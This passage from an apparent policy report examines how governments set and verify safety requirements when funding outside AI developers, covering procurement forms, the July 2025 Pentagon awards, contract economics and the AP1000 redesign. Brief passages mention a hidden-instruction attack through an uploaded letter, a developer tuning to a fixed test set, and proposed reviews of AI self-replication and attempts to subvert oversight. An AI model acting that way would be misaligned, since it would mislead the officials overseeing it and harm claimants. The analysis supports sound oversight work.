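# Setting and verifying safety requirements when a government funds outside AI developers

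## How governments pay outside companies to build AI

Governments that want an AI system usually pay a private company to build, adapt or supply it. But officials remain accountable for what the system does once people rely on it, so they set safety requirements, which are conditions on the system or its development that the company must meet to limit harm. For example, they might require that an assistant not reveal personal records, or that the company protect a model's files from theft.

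Officials can set a requirement before award (when the government signs with a chosen developer), during the work, or once the system is running. The developer can design for an early requirement, but officials may ask for the wrong thing because nobody has seen the system yet. A later requirement can draw on better knowledge, but somebody may have to pay to redo work. The timings available to officials depend on what the government pays for. A government can set terms for every stage of a model's development if it funds the model from the first day, but not if the model already exists when funding begins.

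### Requirement, verification, validation and certification

Suppose a benefits office pays a company for an assistant that answers claimants' questions. The agreement's one requirement is that the assistant must not disclose one claimant's record to another and must withstand 1,000 scripted attempts to make it do so.

Verification means checking, with evidence, that the developer has met a stated requirement. Here a tester runs the 1,000 attempts and reads the logs. Validation means checking that the assistant is safe and useful in the real office, with real claimants. The office might find that the assistant protects every record but wrongly tells people with unusual cases that they do not qualify, so some never apply. Verification would not catch this, because no requirement covers it. In certification, an authorized official reviews the evidence and signs a formal finding that it shows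 compliance with the requirements. An assistant can therefore pass verification and be certified but still be unfit for the office. This danger is probably greater with general-purpose models than with single-purpose software, because nobody can list in advance everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do.

### Who pays, who owns, who decides

Buying a finished product is the simplest arrangement. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the US government, agreed with the AI company Anthropic to offer Anthropic's Claude assistant to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Under a later deal for OpenAI's ChatGPT, GSA says agencies order through a standing catalogue of negotiated offers and pay based on how much they use. In this kind of purchase, the company has already paid for development and hopes to recover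 the cost from all its customers. It keeps the product, and the government gets a right to use it. Officials can refuse to buy, or insist on particular settings and hosting, but they have no say in how the company made the model, so a safety requirement mainly limits which existing products they can buy.

Under a development contract, the government pays for the work itself, either at a fixed price or by reimbursing the company's costs and adding a fee. In the United States, such contracts normally follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchasing, and defence contracts also follow a supplement to it. Officials can write a detailed specification, and the standard clauses give them powers that few commercial customers have. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, points to the disputes clause, which requires a contractor to keep working diligently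 while it contests a decision. He also describes the performance reports, filed at least once a year, that officials consult when the same company bids again. His example is Project Maven, a Pentagon project for which Google used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel the work. The contract is not public, but Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel. Google continued the work and later declined to seek follow-on contracts.

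The government does not automatically own the AI it pays companies to develop. The Pentagon usually gets its rights through a licence from the developer, which usually covers the data needed to install, operate and maintain a system and to train its users, but not upgrades. Trope traces the department's worry about this to its experience with weapons. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Army and the Air Force could not freely change their maintenance plans for equipment including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, because they lacked rights to technical data. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance to its contracting officers on securing such rights for AI systems. Lacking these rights also affects safety, because if only the developer may alter a model, officials who add a safety requirement later must rely on the developer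 to carry it out, at a price the developer sets.

The Pentagon signed its best-known AI deals as other transaction agreements, a looser legal form for research or prototypes that lies outside most standard procurement regulations. The two sides negotiate payment, ownership and control with few terms set in advance. The company has to keep working through a dispute only if the agreement includes that duty. In 2017 Congress told the Secretary of Defense to prefer these agreements to contracts and grants for prototyping, where the Secretary considers it appropriate; the provision is a note to the U.S. Code section *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. The U.S. Code limits which prototype projects qualify. A project can qualify if a nontraditional defence contractor (roughly, a company that has not recently held a defence contract under the full federal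 cost-accounting rules) takes a significant part in it, or if at least a third of the money comes from outside the federal government.

In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they favoured flexible, negotiated and quickly awarded agreements over fixed requirements and unfamiliar regulations. This suggests that a long list of fixed requirements can deter some bidders, but it does not show whether flexible agreements produce safer systems.

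A research grant gives the government the least control. The recipient, often a university or a nonprofit, proposes the work, and the government pays for all or part of it because it wants the knowledge to exist. In the United States, the recipient can generally keep ownership of its inventions, while the government gets a free licence to use them. Officials choose the topic and set conditions on reporting and conduct, but they do not specify a product. Governments also fund some research through ordinary contracts, with the obligations those carry. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a $14.2 million cost-plus-fixed-fee contract with a Georgia Tech research corporation for 36 months of work on quantum sensing and electromagnetic warfare.

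### Where the money enters

A general-purpose AI model passes through roughly six stages, which overlap. Developers test during training as well as after it, and an update can send a model back through several stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | The developer collects and filters a very large body of text, code, images and other material. | The developer |
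| Pretraining | The model learns general patterns from that material. This is the first and usually the largest stage of training. | The developer |
| Post-training | Further training shapes the model's behaviour: how it follows instructions, what it refuses, which special skills it has. | The developer for the general version; the government for a version adapted to its own data |
| Testing | Testers look for errors, dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. | The developer for general tests; the government for tests on its own tasks |
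| Deployment | Engineers connect the model to users, files, tools and networks. | The government, through fees or integration work |
| Updates | The developer changes the model or replaces it with a newer one. | The developer for the new model; the government for access and renewed adaptation |

Government funding therefore tends to start at post-training or later. Grants fund earlier work, but they mostly support research that many developers use, and they give officials no control over any particular model.

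### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. All four companies make frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which an AI system carries out a series of steps with limited human direction, for warfighting, intelligence and office work. OpenAI described its award more mildly, as a pilot that would improve health care for service members, the handling of purchasing data and cyber defence. It added that every use had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies.

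Each award is a fixed-amount prototype other transaction agreement. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists agreements with Anthropic, Google Public Sector and a San Francisco company named AIQ Phase. AIQ Phase is presumably xAI's contracting entity, since the terms match and no other entry fits. The department had listed OpenAI's agreement a month earlier.

The $200 million is a ceiling. At award, the department obligated $1,999,998 to each company, about one per cent of the maximum. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an aggregator's copy of federal award data, still showed a total of about $2 million for OpenAI at the end of March 2026. The Pentagon may also pay these companies through separate or classified agreements, which these figures would not include.

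The records give different end dates for these agreements. The official notices put completion at July 2026, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* gives it an end date of 14 July 2027. HigherGov also shows an extension of OpenAI's agreement from June 2026 to June 2027. The listed dates are a poor guide to how the work went, since the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over the terms of a follow-up deal.

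The date on which each company trained its model matters more for safety requirements than the dates in the notices, but no notice gives it. In the HigherGov records for OpenAI and Anthropic, both agreements show significant participation by a nontraditional contractor and no non-government funding, so neither company seems to have needed to pay a third of the prototype's cost. Their large private spending had come earlier. The agreements fit Bowne's description of AI as a technology that commercial industry has mostly funded and advanced for civilian uses, unlike military technologies that grew from federal money. CDAO called its approach "commercial-first" and spoke of building on commercially available solutions. Anthropic said that agencies across the national security community were already using its Claude Gov models, and that it would now develop prototypes fine-tuned on defence data,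 which means giving an existing model further training. $2 million would cover only a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

The contracts were therefore awarded too late to set requirements before the base models were developed. Officials could ask how a company had chosen its pretraining data or protected the model during training, and they could reject a supplier whose answers were poor, but they could change how that work was done only by having the company train another model. For the prototypes, the contracts were awarded before work began. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports, from contract papers obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, that the companies agreed to build tools for purposes from logistics to military intelligence and that the Pentagon later added deliverables. Requirements on fine-tuning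 data, permitted actions, human approval or testing could still have shaped all of that work from the start.

It is hard to establish how much checking came before the awards. When DefenseScoop, a defence technology news outlet, asked what had shown that the models could be trusted for military tasks, an official replied by describing what the awards were for. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, acknowledged in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that some experimental contracts may not require testing or risk assessment. She argued that these contracts should, because the Pentagon had tied them to critical national security problems. One counterargument is that a prototype exists partly so that its buyer can find out what is wrong with it. But that argument holds only while the prototype stays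 out of real operations, and somebody has to decide when it may enter them.

### When the government pays for the model itself

A government could instead commission a new model and fund it from data selection onwards. It would then award the contract before any stage in the table begins. Officials could set requirements for the training data, for security during pretraining and for the results that should halt a training run, and they could withhold money at each point. The government would also bear the cost and the risk that the model performs worse than expected.

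*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 forecasting study, estimated how likely such a project is. Under its definition, a project counts only if the government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, acquires the finished model, and is free to deploy it as it sees fit. Buying a system after a company has built it does not count, and neither does regulating the company closely. The July 2025 agreements would not qualify because they adapted models that the companies had already decided to train.

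Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in a three-hour online workshop. They gave private estimates, saw one another's reasons and some historical data, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, without having to reach a consensus. The question was about the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, measured by progress on algorithms. Participants had to assume that somebody in the United States develops such a system by the end of 2035, so the forecast does not cover how likely that is.

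On that assumption they put the chance of a government-led project at 34% on average. The parts were:

- a consortium of several laboratories under government leadership, 14%;
- a single private contractor that signs voluntarily, 9%;
- a government laboratory, 4%;
- a company's project that the government takes over midway, 4%;
- a company that the government compels by law, 3%.

These are the considered guesses of eleven people, whose 90% intervals ran on average from 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%, and discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate. Other methods gave quite different answers. The organisers had collected 35 past US innovations in five groups and found that government-led projects were behind 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the notable AI developments. A simple statistical model that treated all five groups as equally relevant produced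 59%. The forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 13% for a similar question. The workshop took place before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which might have raised or lowered the estimates.

The 9% case is the purest form of a government funding an outside developer, since one company would run the whole project under contract, from the first training run to the finished system. A consortium could work similarly if its members were private. Participants thought the government would lean towards these less coercive forms because they give it access to private-sector talent. They also thought AI might advance too quickly for the government to organise a project in time. The government would then have to bargain over a model that somebody else had already trained.

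## Deciding which requirements to fix before award and which to leave open

Officials have the most bargaining power shortly before award, while several companies are still competing for the contract. If officials leave a safety requirement open until they know more about the system, they must settle it with the company that already holds the contract.

### The case for fixing requirements early

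Suppose two companies bid to build the benefits office's assistant, and each can do the basic work for $50 million. One of them adds $4 million for a safeguard that keeps claimants' records separate. Unless the office requires the safeguard, that company bids $54 million and loses. A requirement means both companies must include the safeguard in their bids, so competition helps hold down its price along with the price of everything else.

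Gaps in the requirements can also attract bidders who plan to profit from them. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, report a common belief in the building trade that contractors read a buyer's plans looking for flaws. If only one contractor notices a flaw that will bring $1 million in profit from later changes, that contractor can underbid everyone else and make the money back after award. Bajari and his coauthors expect this to be a bigger problem on complex projects.

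A developer can also design a system to meet a requirement that it knows about from the start. For example, it could build the assistant so that each conversation can reach only one claimant's file, which leaves no other record to disclose. If the office raises the requirement only after the developer has built the assistant around a shared database, engineers have to rebuild the connections and repeat the tests. Some AI safeguards are much easier to add late than others, depending on the stage of development they affect.

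Finally, the government grows dependent on its supplier. Staff learn the supplier's tools, the office moves its data into them, and the losing bidders give their teams other work. The office could easily have turned the company down before award, but a year later it might have to interrupt a public service to replace the company.

### The case for waiting

Officials cannot write a good requirement for a danger they have not thought of. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that new abilities in AI models can surprise even their developers, and that the relationship between training compute and performance is poorly understood. Testing a working system can reveal dangers that officials would not have listed during planning.

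An early requirement can also commit the office to the wrong test. Suppose claimants at the benefits office start uploading letters, and someone hides an instruction to the assistant in one. If none of the 1,000 scripted attempts includes an uploaded letter, the developer can meet the requirement while the assistant remains vulnerable to this attack. The office then has to pay for a change to get the protection it wanted all along. The fixed test might also have made things worse if the developer worked on the 1,000 scripts instead of on attacks that real people would try.

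Strict terms can also drive off capable firms. The AI companies in Bowne's survey preferred flexible, negotiated agreements to fixed requirements. But *Winning by Default* (Kang and Miller, 2015), a study of why so few firms bid for government contracts, lists lower costs of soliciting and processing bids among the possible benefits of restricting entry. A safety requirement is also meant to exclude firms that cannot meet it. The government loses out when a firm that could have met the goal stays away because of paperwork, or because the prescribed test does not suit its product.

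David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general problem, which scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, he argued, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as adding that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time those harms were clear, whole societies had already organized themselves around the car.

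Collingridge thought that early prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that ease of correction costs money, and that early on nobody can estimate how much of it is worth paying for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy also doubts that early ignorance is so complete for most technologies. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the first cars.

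Croy's point matters for AI because one project can contain both kinds of risk. Benefits offices have held private records for decades and know how leaks harm people, so they can write a requirement about leaks before award. Officials funding a new frontier model are closer to the position of 1908 when they try to list the dangerous things it might learn to do.

### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

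Economists call a contract incomplete if it has no terms for some event, or has terms that turn out to be impractical. Every contract for complex work is incomplete to some degree, and the gaps affect who has bargaining power later.

Suppose the benefits office left out the safeguard and discovers after award that it needs it. The safeguard would have cost $4 million at the start, but it now costs the developer $10 million because engineers must redo finished work. Replacing the developer would cost the office $30 million, so both sides are better off agreeing on any price between $10 million and $30 million than parting. If they split the difference, the office pays $20 million. This is hold-up, in which one side uses the other's dependence to charge more than the change costs. The government could also hold up the developer if it could add duties for free after the developer had hired staff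 and turned down other work. Bidders who expect that will raise their prices or stay away.

Bajari and Tadelis (2001) modeled this problem in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, with the construction industry in mind. The buyer chooses how to pay and how much detail to put in the plans, which is expensive to add. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it keeps costs down, but each change to the plans requires a new negotiation. Under a cost-plus contract, which reimburses costs and adds a fee, the contractor has less reason to save money but also less reason to fight over changes. They conclude that buyers should prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects.

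The simplified version by Bajari and colleagues makes the reasoning easier to follow. Leaving out the number of bidders, the buyer tries to maximise

τv + (1 − τ)v(y) − c(y) − d(τ, T).

Here τ is the probability that the plans cover whatever happens, v is the value of a project that meets the buyer's needs, and y is the type of contract. If the plans don't cover what happens, the buyer gets only v(y), which is lower under a fixed price because the two sides waste more time and money haggling. The production cost, c(y), is also lower under a fixed price. Writing the plans costs d, which rises with their completeness τ and the project's complexity T.

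For a given set of plans, a cost-plus contract is the better choice when the expected savings from avoiding haggling over gaps exceed the extra cost of production. If cost-plus adds $3 million to production and would save $10 million in haggling if the plans have a gap, the buyer should choose it once the chance of a gap passes 30%. Complexity favors cost-plus because it makes complete plans more expensive, so buyers leave more gaps.

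The three economists compared this theory with about 4,100 private building projects in Northern California, mostly from the late 1990s. Private owners negotiated directly with a contractor on 44% of them and used fully open bidding on only 18%. They were more likely to negotiate on projects with a higher value, a larger floor area or more kinds of work. Public bodies in the region used competitive bidding for 97% of their building projects, which the economists take as a sign that governments lose money on complex work. The data cannot confirm this because they include neither project outcomes nor contract types. Owners might also have negotiated for a different reason, to let contractors point out flaws in the plans, since a sealed bid contains little except a price. Officials can therefore settle a requirement early with bidders' help, if the rules allow them to discuss drafts.

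*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, a later study of highway paving by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, estimated that adapting contracts cost about 10% of the winning bid on average. Paving is routine work, so the share for a new AI system could well be higher.

An earlier version, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2000), also concluded that when the product is more complex, a buyer does better to make it in-house. Few governments could do this with a frontier model. A government that must use an outside developer has to seek a contract that can be adjusted instead.

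*Construction Contracts* (Chakravarty and MacLeod, 2006) describes one way to change requirements after award. It examines the standard building contracts of the American Institute of Architects, which the industry has used and revised since 1914. Even at a fixed price, these contracts let the owner order changes while the work is under way. The contractor must make small changes for free. It must also make large ones, but the owner has to cover the extra cost, which the contractor must document. The reasoning is that a contractor's costs are easier to measure than an owner's private need for a change, so the owner should decide on changes and reimburse the contractor for them.

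They illustrate this with a homeowner who agrees to pay $5,000 to have a house painted bright pink. After the painter buys $1,000 of paint, the owner learns that local rules allow only light grey, with a $10,000 fine for anything else. If the painter could insist on pink, it could demand a share of the fine the owner would avoid by switching. Under the standard terms, the painter must use grey, the owner pays $1,000 for the wasted paint, and the painter still makes the $1,000 profit it expected.

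The analogy with AI has limits. A builder can document the cost of moving a wall with invoices and timesheets. A model developer might say that retraining ties up computers it needed for a commercial release, and outsiders would struggle to check what that cost. These economic models also include only the buyer's and seller's gains and losses, so they leave out harm to other people, such as a claimant whose record leaks.

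### When waiting is worth it

The hold-up example had three prices for the same safeguard: $4 million to build in, $10 million for the developer's actual work later and $20 million after a bargain. Suppose that the office could also have reserved the right to add the safeguard, by paying $0.5 million at award for a term that lets it order the change at documented cost. Let q be the probability that the safeguard proves necessary. In millions of dollars, the expected costs are:

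- building it in: 4, whatever happens;
- waiting: 20q;
- reserving the right: 0.5 + 10q.

Waiting costs the same as reserving when 20q = 0.5 + 10q, which gives q = 0.05. Reserving costs the same as building in when 0.5 + 10q = 4, which gives q = 0.35. So waiting is cheapest if q, the chance of needing the safeguard, is below 5%, reserving is cheapest from 5% to 35%, and building in is cheapest above 35%.

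| Chance that the safeguard proves necessary | Waiting | Reserving the right | Building in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 35% | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 5.5 | 4 |

Without the option to reserve, officials should build the safeguard in once q passes 20%. A cheap right to order changes therefore lets them postpone some decisions they would otherwise have to make at award. It also partly answers Croy's objection, because officials do not need a precise estimate of q when any figure between 5% and 35% leads to the same choice.

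These sums assume that nobody suffers while the safeguard is missing. Suppose instead that, if the safeguard proves necessary, people suffer harm worth H million dollars before the developer adds it. Waiting and reserving both incur this harm, so the probability above which reserving is cheaper than waiting stays at 5%. Building in avoids the harm, so the probability above which officials should build in becomes 3.5 ÷ (10 + H). It falls from 35% with no harm to 17.5% with $10 million of harm and 10% with $25 million. At $60 million it reaches 5%, and reserving is no longer the cheapest choice at any probability. Above $60 million, officials should build in whenever q exceeds 4 ÷ (20 + H), which is about 0.4% if the harm would be $1 billion.

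A reserved right might also speed up the repair, because nobody has to argue about whether the developer must do it. Suppose the fault does $1 million of harm a month and lasts ten months if the office waits but four if it has reserved the right. Reserving the right is then better than waiting above about 3%, and building the requirement in is better than reserving the right above 25%.

Officials who act early may build the wrong safeguard and have to pay $20 million for the right one anyway, which is a reason to wait. If the chance of building the wrong one is one in four, and harm is again ignored, building in costs $(4 + 5q) million, which is less than reserving only when q is above 70%. If the chance is one in two, building in costs $(4 + 10q) million, which is always $3.5 million more than reserving.

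The result therefore depends on how well officials understand the danger and how bad it would be. They should build in protection against a familiar danger that would do serious harm. If they suspect a danger but do not yet know what would prevent it, they should at least buy the right to act later. Both rules work only if officials count the harm to everybody. The benefits office would pay for the safeguard, but claimants would suffer most of the harm from a leak, so an office that considers only its own budget will set H near zero and wait too often.

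### Splitting a requirement into four parts

Officials rarely have to settle a whole requirement at once. Most requirements contain four parts, and each can have its own date.

| Part | In the benefits office | When to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | The assistant must not disclose one claimant's record to another. | Before award |
| Numerical threshold | No disclosures in 1,000 attempts. | A provisional figure before award, a final one after early tests |
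| Test method | Who writes the attempts, what they include, and whether the developer sees them first. | An outline before award, the details before each round of tests |
| Rights to information and to stop work | Officials may read logs and test results, and may suspend the work or the launch. | Before award |

The office can fix the goal before award because the goal depends on its obligations to claimants, which it already knows. Bidders can then roughly estimate the cost of meeting the goal and rule out designs that would make it hard to meet. The office should also secure its rights before award because officials need them to settle the other requirements. Without access to test results, they cannot choose a sensible threshold later, and if they ask for access after award, the developer can charge for it.

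The threshold and the test method are harder to settle in advance, partly because each affects the other. If the assistant discloses nothing in 1,000 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. If officials later decide to accept at most 1 in 10,000, they will need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Either result covers only the kinds of attack that the testers included.

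Company safety policies can easily omit a test method or a threshold. In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed the published frameworks of the leading AI developers. She found that only xAI had specified the benchmarks and evaluations it would use to track dangerous abilities, and that even xAI had not decided which scores would lead to which response.

Fixing goals and rights early and thresholds later seems sensible, but a sceptic can reply that a goal without a test cannot be enforced. The developer can always claim to have met a requirement such as "must not disclose", and the office cannot prove otherwise until the two sides agree on what counts as a failure. Once it has the contract, the developer gains from delaying that agreement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar criticism of a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, finding that enforcement would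 depend on terms the framework had not yet defined.

The objection is right about a bare goal, but a provisional threshold largely answers it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that officials in a government-led project set very conservative thresholds for reporting dangerous abilities while researchers work out better ones. A strict provisional figure binds the developer from the first day, and bidders can price it. Under a vague goal the developer would benefit from delay, but a strict figure gives it a reason to help improve the test, since good evidence might persuade officials to relax the threshold.

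Officials must also be able to lower the figure if they started too high. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes federal standards for AI developers that could never drop below a level already set, with an emergency power for the government to step in when the standards can't keep up with a threat. This protects the public from gradual weakening, but it would also make a cautious first guess permanent, and regulators who know this may start low. A contract can avoid the problem by setting a permanent minimum and labelling anything stricter as provisional.

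The contract also has to say what happens if nobody sets the final threshold in time. The developer gains from delay if work continues by default, but stopping work lets a slow government office hold up a developer that has done everything right. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a government body would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The institute concluded that this check would constrain developers only to the extent that the evaluator had the staff and tools to keep up. For dangerous systems, stopping by default is probably better, provided that the government pays for delays it causes, because bidders will otherwise add the risk to their prices.

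### Proposals for AI

On 11 May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked President Trump to make federal contracts depend on a safety review. Godoy reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026) that the White House was then considering how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos model, which could make complex cyberattacks easier and quicker. Under the proposal, a large developer would be eligible for federal contracts only if it completed a government evaluation and received a "greenlight" before releasing a frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some companies' models by voluntary agreement, would help develop the evaluation methods.

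The review would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The group targeted companies instead of models because a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software and computing power around it, so a technical definition could soon become obsolete. It wanted the review to cover at least cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also suggested other areas, including self-replication and attempts to subvert oversight.

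The proposal has the main advantages of an early requirement, because every large bidder would face the same review before award and no agency would have to negotiate it contract by contract. The group also argued that the administration could begin at once, before Congress created a permanent enforcement office. Of the four parts, the proposal fixes the areas of danger and the government's right to refuse a company, and leaves the methods and pass marks to technical staff. But like the July 2025 agreements, it comes too late to affect pretraining.

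The review would also leave some gaps for individual agencies to fill. A model could pass every test on weapons and cyberattacks and still give eligible claimants with unusual cases the wrong answer about whether they qualify. A small company that builds an assistant on another company's model would fall below the thresholds, although that supplier might not.

Its force would depend on how much companies want federal work. The July 2025 agreements guaranteed each company about $2 million, which is 0.4% of a year's AI revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A company might forgo that sum to avoid delaying a commercial release. It would be more reluctant to give up the chance of earning up to the $200 million ceiling, or to lose every federal customer at once.

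The government would also be judging companies that it buys from and sometimes quarrels with. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that an agency's reviewers step aside when the agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review. Otherwise, in a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic earlier that year, officials who wanted different contract terms could use a safety review to get them.

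Limited capacity is another obstacle. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models before release, but considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small. The government has so far not required such vetting. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security, created a classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities but kept the approach voluntary.

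Officials could fix much more in advance if the government commissioned a model itself. For such a project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals (such as every quarter), each time effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up beforehand. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Under their own policies, OpenAI evaluated its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. The level that triggers a report should be well below the level that triggers a pause, so that leaders have time to react. Before each new stage, the teams would have to make a positive case that it was safe to proceed. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress,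 could refuse permission to train a new model.

This plan follows the compromise closely, since it sets the reporting duties and the power to stop at the start and leaves many of the numbers for later. Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but nobody has tried the plan on a real project. The plan also concerns a project under direct government control. In a contract with a private company, the agreement would have to include the board's powers before award, because the company would have little reason to accept them afterwards.

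Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, recommend that the government pay for better tests as part of the programme. Martell was the first head of the Pentagon office that later made the July 2025 awards. They propose a public, civilian effort modelled on the Apollo moon programme, with heavy investment in safety and security research and rigorous testing for threats to national security. They warn that nuclear power lost public trust in the United States despite causing few deaths there, and that AI could lose it too. If a programme funds test research from the start, officials should have better evidence when they replace their provisional thresholds.

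Companies that sell to many customers have reasons to prefer ordinary commercial terms, such as the usage policies that OpenAI applied to its Pentagon award. A company can argue that a special government version needs its own tests and updates and may fall behind the public one, including in security fixes. Millions of users will find more faults than one office could. Agencies that buy on common terms can also choose from more suppliers and start sooner, which fits the Pentagon's "commercial-first" approach.

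This argument is strongest where the government faces the same risks as other customers. A bank wants its assistant to keep records private as much as a benefits office does, so the developer already has a commercial reason to prevent leaks. It is weaker where the risk comes from the government's own use. Few commercial customers need an assistant that judges unusual benefit claims correctly, and a claimant who receives a wrong answer cannot take the claim to a competing office. Officials can often accept the standard product's terms for the shared risks and use their bargaining power before award to secure the requirements that no other customer will ask for.

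## What late requirements have cost in other government programmes

The figures in the benefits office example, where a late safeguard cost $20 million instead of $4 million, were made up. There is better evidence from some real programmes. Westinghouse had to meet a new safety rule after regulators had certified its reactor design, and weapons programmes have often changed requirements midway. Economists and engineers have also studied late changes to roads, spacecraft and software. Other things usually went wrong in these cases too, so it helps to know which costs to look for.

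### Five kinds of cost

Suppose the office's $20 million breaks down like this:

| Kind of cost | What happens at the benefits office | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Engineers work out how to keep claimants' records separate, and which other parts that affects. | 2 |
| Discarded work | They scrap the shared database and build a replacement. | 4 |
| Repeated testing | Testers rerun tests that the assistant had already passed. | 3 |
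| Idle staff | Installers and trainers wait, on full pay, for the new version. | 1 |
| Renegotiation | The developer, which no longer has rivals, charges more than its costs. | 10 |

The office would have spent $4 million on the safeguard in any case, so lateness costs it $16 million. Of that, $6 million pays for extra work and waiting, and the other $10 million is a transfer from taxpayers to the developer that pays for neither. A right to order changes at documented cost can remove most of the transfer but does little to reduce the $6 million. That amount falls only if the developer learns of the requirement sooner or has built something that is easy to alter. The table leaves out the effect on claimants, who have to wait longer for the service.

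### The AP1000 shield building

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, certified Westinghouse's AP1000 design in January 2006. Electricity companies could then apply to build an AP1000 without proving the safety of the whole design again. A steel vessel encloses the reactor. A shield building surrounds the vessel, blocks radiation, keeps out tornado debris and holds up a tank of emergency cooling water. It also works as a chimney that draws air past the steel vessel to carry away heat. Engineers who change the building for one of these purposes therefore have to check it again for the others.

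After the attacks of September 2001, the commission ordered operating plants to prepare for large fires and explosions. It proposed a rule on aircraft impacts for new plants in October 2007 and issued the final version, *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors*, in June 2009. The rule requires applicants to analyse the crash of a large commercial aircraft into their plant. They must show that, with little action by operators, either the reactor core would stay cool or the containment would stay intact, and either the spent fuel would still be cooled or the spent fuel pool would stay intact.

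The final rule was stricter than the proposal and covered more plants. The proposal had asked designers to limit the effects of a crash only as far as practicable. Most commenters argued that the rule would miss its aim if companies could still build new plants to the four designs that the commission had already certified. The commission agreed and extended the rule to the AP1000.

The commission exempted plants that were already running or had construction permits. It reasoned that builders might have finished the design and begun construction, and that the cost of redesign would be unwarranted for a rule that went beyond what it considered adequate protection. The rule also did not force Westinghouse to amend its certified design, because an electricity company could do the analysis for its own plant. The commission chose this arrangement to avoid delays, and accepted that it might make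 plants less alike.

Westinghouse dealt with aircraft impacts in an amendment it had begun for other reasons. It had applied in May 2007, five months before the commission proposed the rule, to fill in design details, make corrections and standardise the plants that several companies planned to build. It then replaced most of the shield building's reinforced concrete wall with steel and concrete modules. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear reactor gets OK on aircraft impact* attributes the redesign to the aircraft rule. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, said the change appeared to be an attempt to cut costs by making parts off site. Westinghouse may well have had both reasons.

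On 15 October 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) told Westinghouse by letter that it would have to modify its new shield building. Westinghouse had to show that each module would act as a single unit under load, and that the joints between the modules and the remaining concrete would hold. It also had to support its design for the ring that anchors the roof, with either a test or a validated method of analysis. All three demands concerned "design basis" loads, the conditions that every plant must withstand. The commission classes an aircraft attack as beyond the design basis, so it was not objecting to how the building would perform in a crash. According to the commission's news release, *NRC Informs Westinghouse of Safety Issues with AP1000 Shield Building* (2009), they had been discussing the building since October 2008, eight months before the final rule. If the rule prompted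 the redesign, Westinghouse must have been working from the proposed version.
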